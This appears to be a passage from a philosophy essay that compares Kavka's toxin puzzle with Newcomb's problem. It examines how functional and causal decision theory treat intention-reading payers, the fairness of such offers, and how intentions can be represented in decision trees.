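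Even the strict scanner, which registers an intention only in people who would drink whether or not they were paid, has a counterpart in Newcomb's problem. The predictor in the transparent-box version that Yudkowsky and Soares describe considers only what you would do if you saw that the box was full. But in a correction to the 2009 post, Yudkowsky says that the version in Gary Drescher's book is stricter. Drescher's predictor, who is wrong 1 per cent of the time, fills the box only after predicting that you would take it alone whether it looked full or empty. An updateless agent who found the box empty would still leave the thousand dollars behind, just as she would drink the toxin unpaid.

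Goldstein and Cave, in *A Unified Pyrrhonian Resolution of the Toxin Problem, the Surprise Examination*, also conclude that the problems share a structure. In their account, the agent in each problem is trying to win a jackpot. In the toxin puzzle, the jackpot is to intend at midnight to drink and then not drink. In Newcomb's problem, it is to want to take one box, so that the predictor fills it, and then take both. Anyone who tries for the jackpot ends up with conflicting attitudes. In the toxin puzzle, for example, they have to intend to drink while also intending not to.

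Goldstein and Cave notice that a player in Newcomb's problem must think about what the predictor has forecast, while the payer in the toxin puzzle simply waits. They dismiss this as a difference in the mechanism that makes the player's reasoning circular. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain why people feel stuck, but the mechanism matters a great deal to an agent who follows functional decision theory, because she drinks only if the reading of her intention depends on how she reasons.

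### Buying an intention

The wolf wants a lamb and the driver wants a fare, so they care about an intention only as a sign of a later act. Kavka's payer, by contrast, has no use for your drinking and doesn't require it. Greene's argument does not apply to him because he is paying for the intention itself.

The table compares him with a payer who rewards a predicted act, assuming that neither makes mistakes.

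| At midnight | In the afternoon | Payer who rewards the act | Payer who rewards the intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| You intend to drink | You drink | Pays | Pays |
| You intend to drink | You change your mind and refuse | Doesn't pay | Pays |
| You intend to drink | Someone jostles you and you spill the toxin | Doesn't pay | Pays |
| You don't intend to drink | You drink on impulse | Pays | Doesn't pay |

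The spilled toxin is based on Goldstein and Cave's suggestion to drink it in a packed, dark nightclub. If you sincerely intended to drink the toxin but had an even chance of spilling it all, you would still get the million and would save 5,000 dollars on average. A perfect predictor of the act would foresee any spill and withhold the money.

Chance helps differently in Newcomb's problem, where Goldstein and Cave advise someone who wants only the jackpot to toss a coin and take both boxes if it lands heads. The predictor can then only guess, so the player has a one in four chance of winning everything. In their version, box A holds 10,000 dollars, so the coin-tosser expects 505,000 dollars, compared with 990,000 for someone who reliably takes one box. Goldstein and Cave accept that the strategy may not be worth it financially. The strategy isn't available in the toxin puzzle, because someone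 who plans to toss a coin at noon doesn't yet intend to drink.

### When is the offer fair?

Yudkowsky and Soares claim success for FDT only in fair problems, where nothing about the agent matters except what she does. In one of their examples of unfair treatment, a predictor scans someone's brain, finds that he follows CDT, and punishes him for it. This sounds a lot like Kavka's story, in which the payer also scans your brain and pays for a state of mind.

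To see whether his offer is fair, take two people who would do the same thing in the afternoon and ask whether he might treat them differently. More exactly, the offer passes this test if

P(payment given your act and how you came to choose it) = P(payment given your act)

A perfect predictor of acts rewards either every drinker or none, but a perfect scanner of intentions can reward one drinker and not another, because two people who both drink may have had different intentions at midnight.

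Suppose first that everyone's midnight intention matches what she would do. Then the payer rewards anyone who would drink, whatever her reason. This includes a functional agent, an evidential agent who can't see her balance, and someone who drinks out of curiosity. He doesn't pay a causal agent, but only because she would refuse to drink. The offer doesn't penalize her for her decision theory itself, so in this version it is as fair as Newcomb's problem.

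Suppose that two causal agents would both refuse to drink, but one of them can always talk herself at midnight into sincerely intending to drink. With a scanner that is right 99 per cent of the time, she expects 990,000 dollars and the other expects 10,000, although they act identically, so the payer is now rewarding a talent for self-deception. She even does 10,000 dollars better than a functional agent who drinks. This version of the toxin puzzle doesn't count against FDT, but it doesn't support it either, since FDT also recommends that she refuse, because her reading doesn't depend on what she decides in the afternoon.

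The toxin puzzle can also penalise agents who don't plan ahead. An agent who follows functional decision theory but never thinks about tomorrow's choices until they arrive has no intention to drink at midnight, so the scanner finds none. In the afternoon she sees that the reading never depended on her reasoning, and she refuses. Newcomb's predictor could fill the box for the same agent, even if she had never heard of the game, by working out what she would do. In the toxin puzzle, tomorrow's decision usually affects tonight's reading only if the agent thinks about it in advance.

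Whether an agent is paid also depends on what the scanner counts as an intention. Kavka thinks an intention must rest on reasons for the act. Suppose Doctor X, who built the scanner, had programmed it to recognise only reasons based on the effects of drinking. An FDT agent who was certain to drink would then get nothing, because her reason for drinking is that deciding to drink goes together with being paid. The payer would in effect be rewarding one theory of reasons over another. A defender of FDT would call that unfair, while a causal theorist might answer that the scanner uses the correct account of reasons.

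Newcomb's problem can fail the same test. If a predictor relies on where people come from, a one-boxer from one country may have a better chance of the million than a one-boxer from another. The scanner that detects stubbornness fails too, because it favours stubborn refusers over other refusers. Defenders of FDT can say they never promised to win such problems, but that leaves them fewer problems in which to show that FDT does best.

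A problem can pass the test and still be unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game in which you lose if you do the same thing as a stored copy of an agent who follows FDT. The result depends only on what you do, yet a functional agent always loses because she always does what her copy does. They think the right comparison would give a causal agent a game against a copy of himself, but they don't know how to construct such matching games in general. A payer who rewarded only people whose intentions differed from those of a stored functional agent would create the same difficulty.

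### Permission, gratitude and timing

In the toxin puzzle, the payer tells you outright that you may change your mind once you have the money. You have the same freedom in the other cases, since no one prevents a player in Newcomb's problem from taking both boxes, and the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker can't make you pay in town. The permission doesn't change the payoffs, but it makes clear that the payer won't treat refusing to drink as a breach of contract, so you can't get a reason to drink by regarding the deal as a promise.

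You also owe the payer nothing. This distinguishes the toxin puzzle from the usual hitchhiker problem, where gratitude might lead you to pay, but not from Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky tries to remove gratitude from the hitchhiker problem by making both the driver and the traveller perfectly selfish. Even so, the driver has a motive to learn how people will behave in town, because he loses a fare if he misjudges a traveller. Kavka's payer loses nothing extra if you intend to drink and then refuse, so he has no reason to check whether the scanner's readings match later acts, and you have less reason to assume that they do.

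The remaining difference is that in the toxin puzzle, you hear the offer before your intention is read. David Lewis defended two-boxers who end up poor by saying that they never had a chance at the million. In *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 essay collection edited by Arif Ahmed, Spencer similarly thinks that people choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 have better opportunities than those choosing between $1,000 and nothing. Someone who finds her account empty at 10 a.m. can use this defence, because by then the best she can do is avoid the illness.

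An agent who goes unpaid in the toxin puzzle will find it harder to say that she had no chance the evening before. Spencer uses a definition from Ahmed's essay, on which you have an opportunity to get a prize if you get it through something you do, or would have had a real chance of it had you chosen to act differently. At 11 p.m., the payer had not yet decided whether to pay her, so she had an opportunity if she could have chosen to form the intention. In Newcomb's problem, Lewis needed only to point out that the box was already empty, but a causal theorist who wants to excuse her at 11 p.m. needs a claim about what people are able to intend.

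Ahmed prefers another definition: you have an opportunity if your confidence that something will happen depends on what you currently intend. By that standard, everyone facing Kavka's offer at 11 p.m. has the same opportunity, if they trust the scanner. Spencer objects that you could then improve people's opportunities by deluding them. For example, convincing poor people that hard work will make them rich would give them an opportunity to become rich, even if that was impossible.

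The timing is also why Spohn uses the toxin puzzle to explain Newcomb's problem, instead of the other way round. Kavka's payer asks for an early decision, so Spohn doesn't need to suppose that you were committed all along. The toxin puzzle makes the argument clearer but isn't essential to it, because you could also decide early in Newcomb's problem if someone told you about the boxes the day before the prediction.

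### Choosing what you know to be worse

In *The Newxin puzzle*, Andreou (2008) constructs a further case to test people who want to revise the standard picture of rationality. They are dissatisfied with that picture because it allows being rational to stop you from getting what you want, and they want to connect rationality more closely with practical success. Andreou argues that this aim leads to a more radical revision than the debate had suggested.

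The revision is already considerable in the toxin puzzle. According to Spencer, Andreou's essay in Ahmed's collection considers the toxin, Newcomb's problem and the Newxin puzzle alongside Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who accepts money to turn up an electric current in steps too small to feel and ends up in agony. She asks whether you may ever rationally choose an option you know for certain is the worst available. Drinking the toxin is such an option once you have seen your bank statement. Anyone who recommends drinking it must either accept that such a choice can be rational or say that rationality applies to ways of choosing instead of single choices.

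Drinking the toxin may mean choosing a known worst option even if you can't see your balance. Spencer calls taking one box in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem a particularly vivid case of such a choice, but thinks that taking one box in the ordinary version is arguably another. You don't know what is in box B, but you know that taking both boxes would get you more. Likewise, you know that refusing the toxin would leave you 10,000 dollars better off, whatever your balance. The toxin puzzle and Newcomb's problem are equally demanding in this respect, though accepting a day of pain may be harder than leaving money on a table.

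### Intentions in a decision tree

van Hees and Roy see a difficulty for standard decision theory in what they call "autonomous consequences", the effects an intention has apart from the act it leads to. A standard decision tree shows the choices you can make, the chance events that may occur, and a payoff at the end of each path. Usually it has no need of intentions. A perfectly rational agent can work out in advance what she will do at every point she might reach, so her intentions are simply her plan. At most, an intention helps her settle on one of several equally good plans.

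This fails when the payoff depends on why you did something. van Hees and Roy take an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman. One pilot bombs a school to terrorise the enemy. Another bombs a munitions plant, knowing that the blast will kill the children in the school next door. A court may punish only the first for intending to kill children, but a tree with the options "bomb" and "don't bomb" gives both pilots the same payoff. To tell them apart, van Hees and Roy add a branch in which the children have moved elsewhere. In that branch, the first pilot would stay at home, while the second would still bomb the plant. The pilots therefore have different plans, and the payoff can depend on the plan as well as on what happens.

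Van Hees and Roy think this repair isn't enough for the toxin puzzle. Their trees describe people who already have their intentions, whereas Kavka's agent must choose whether to form one. Van Hees and Roy therefore make forming the intention a separate move, which leads to the conflict between consistent planning and getting the highest payoff. They regard that conflict as the central problem in the puzzle.

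Newcomb's problem already causes trouble for standard decision trees, however. A tree fixes the probabilities at each chance event, so if the prediction is a chance event before your choice, its probability can't depend on what you will choose. Letting payoffs depend on plans would solve this, and it could solve the toxin puzzle too. With a perfect scanner, planning to drink is worth $990,000 and planning to refuse is worth nothing. An updateless agent compares her options this way, and for her, forming the intention to drink is simply adopting the plan to drink.

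The tree needs the extra move only to represent someone who forms the intention and then refuses to drink. Including that path treats intending to drink as a choice you can make separately from drinking. Kavka denies that you can form intentions at will, and a functional agent who foresees her afternoon decision has no separate choice to make at midnight. Spohn, by contrast, needs the midnight decision to be a separate event with its own effects. You can analyze Newcomb's problem without settling whether intending is a separate choice, because its predictor rewards what you will do and doesn't require you to intend it first.
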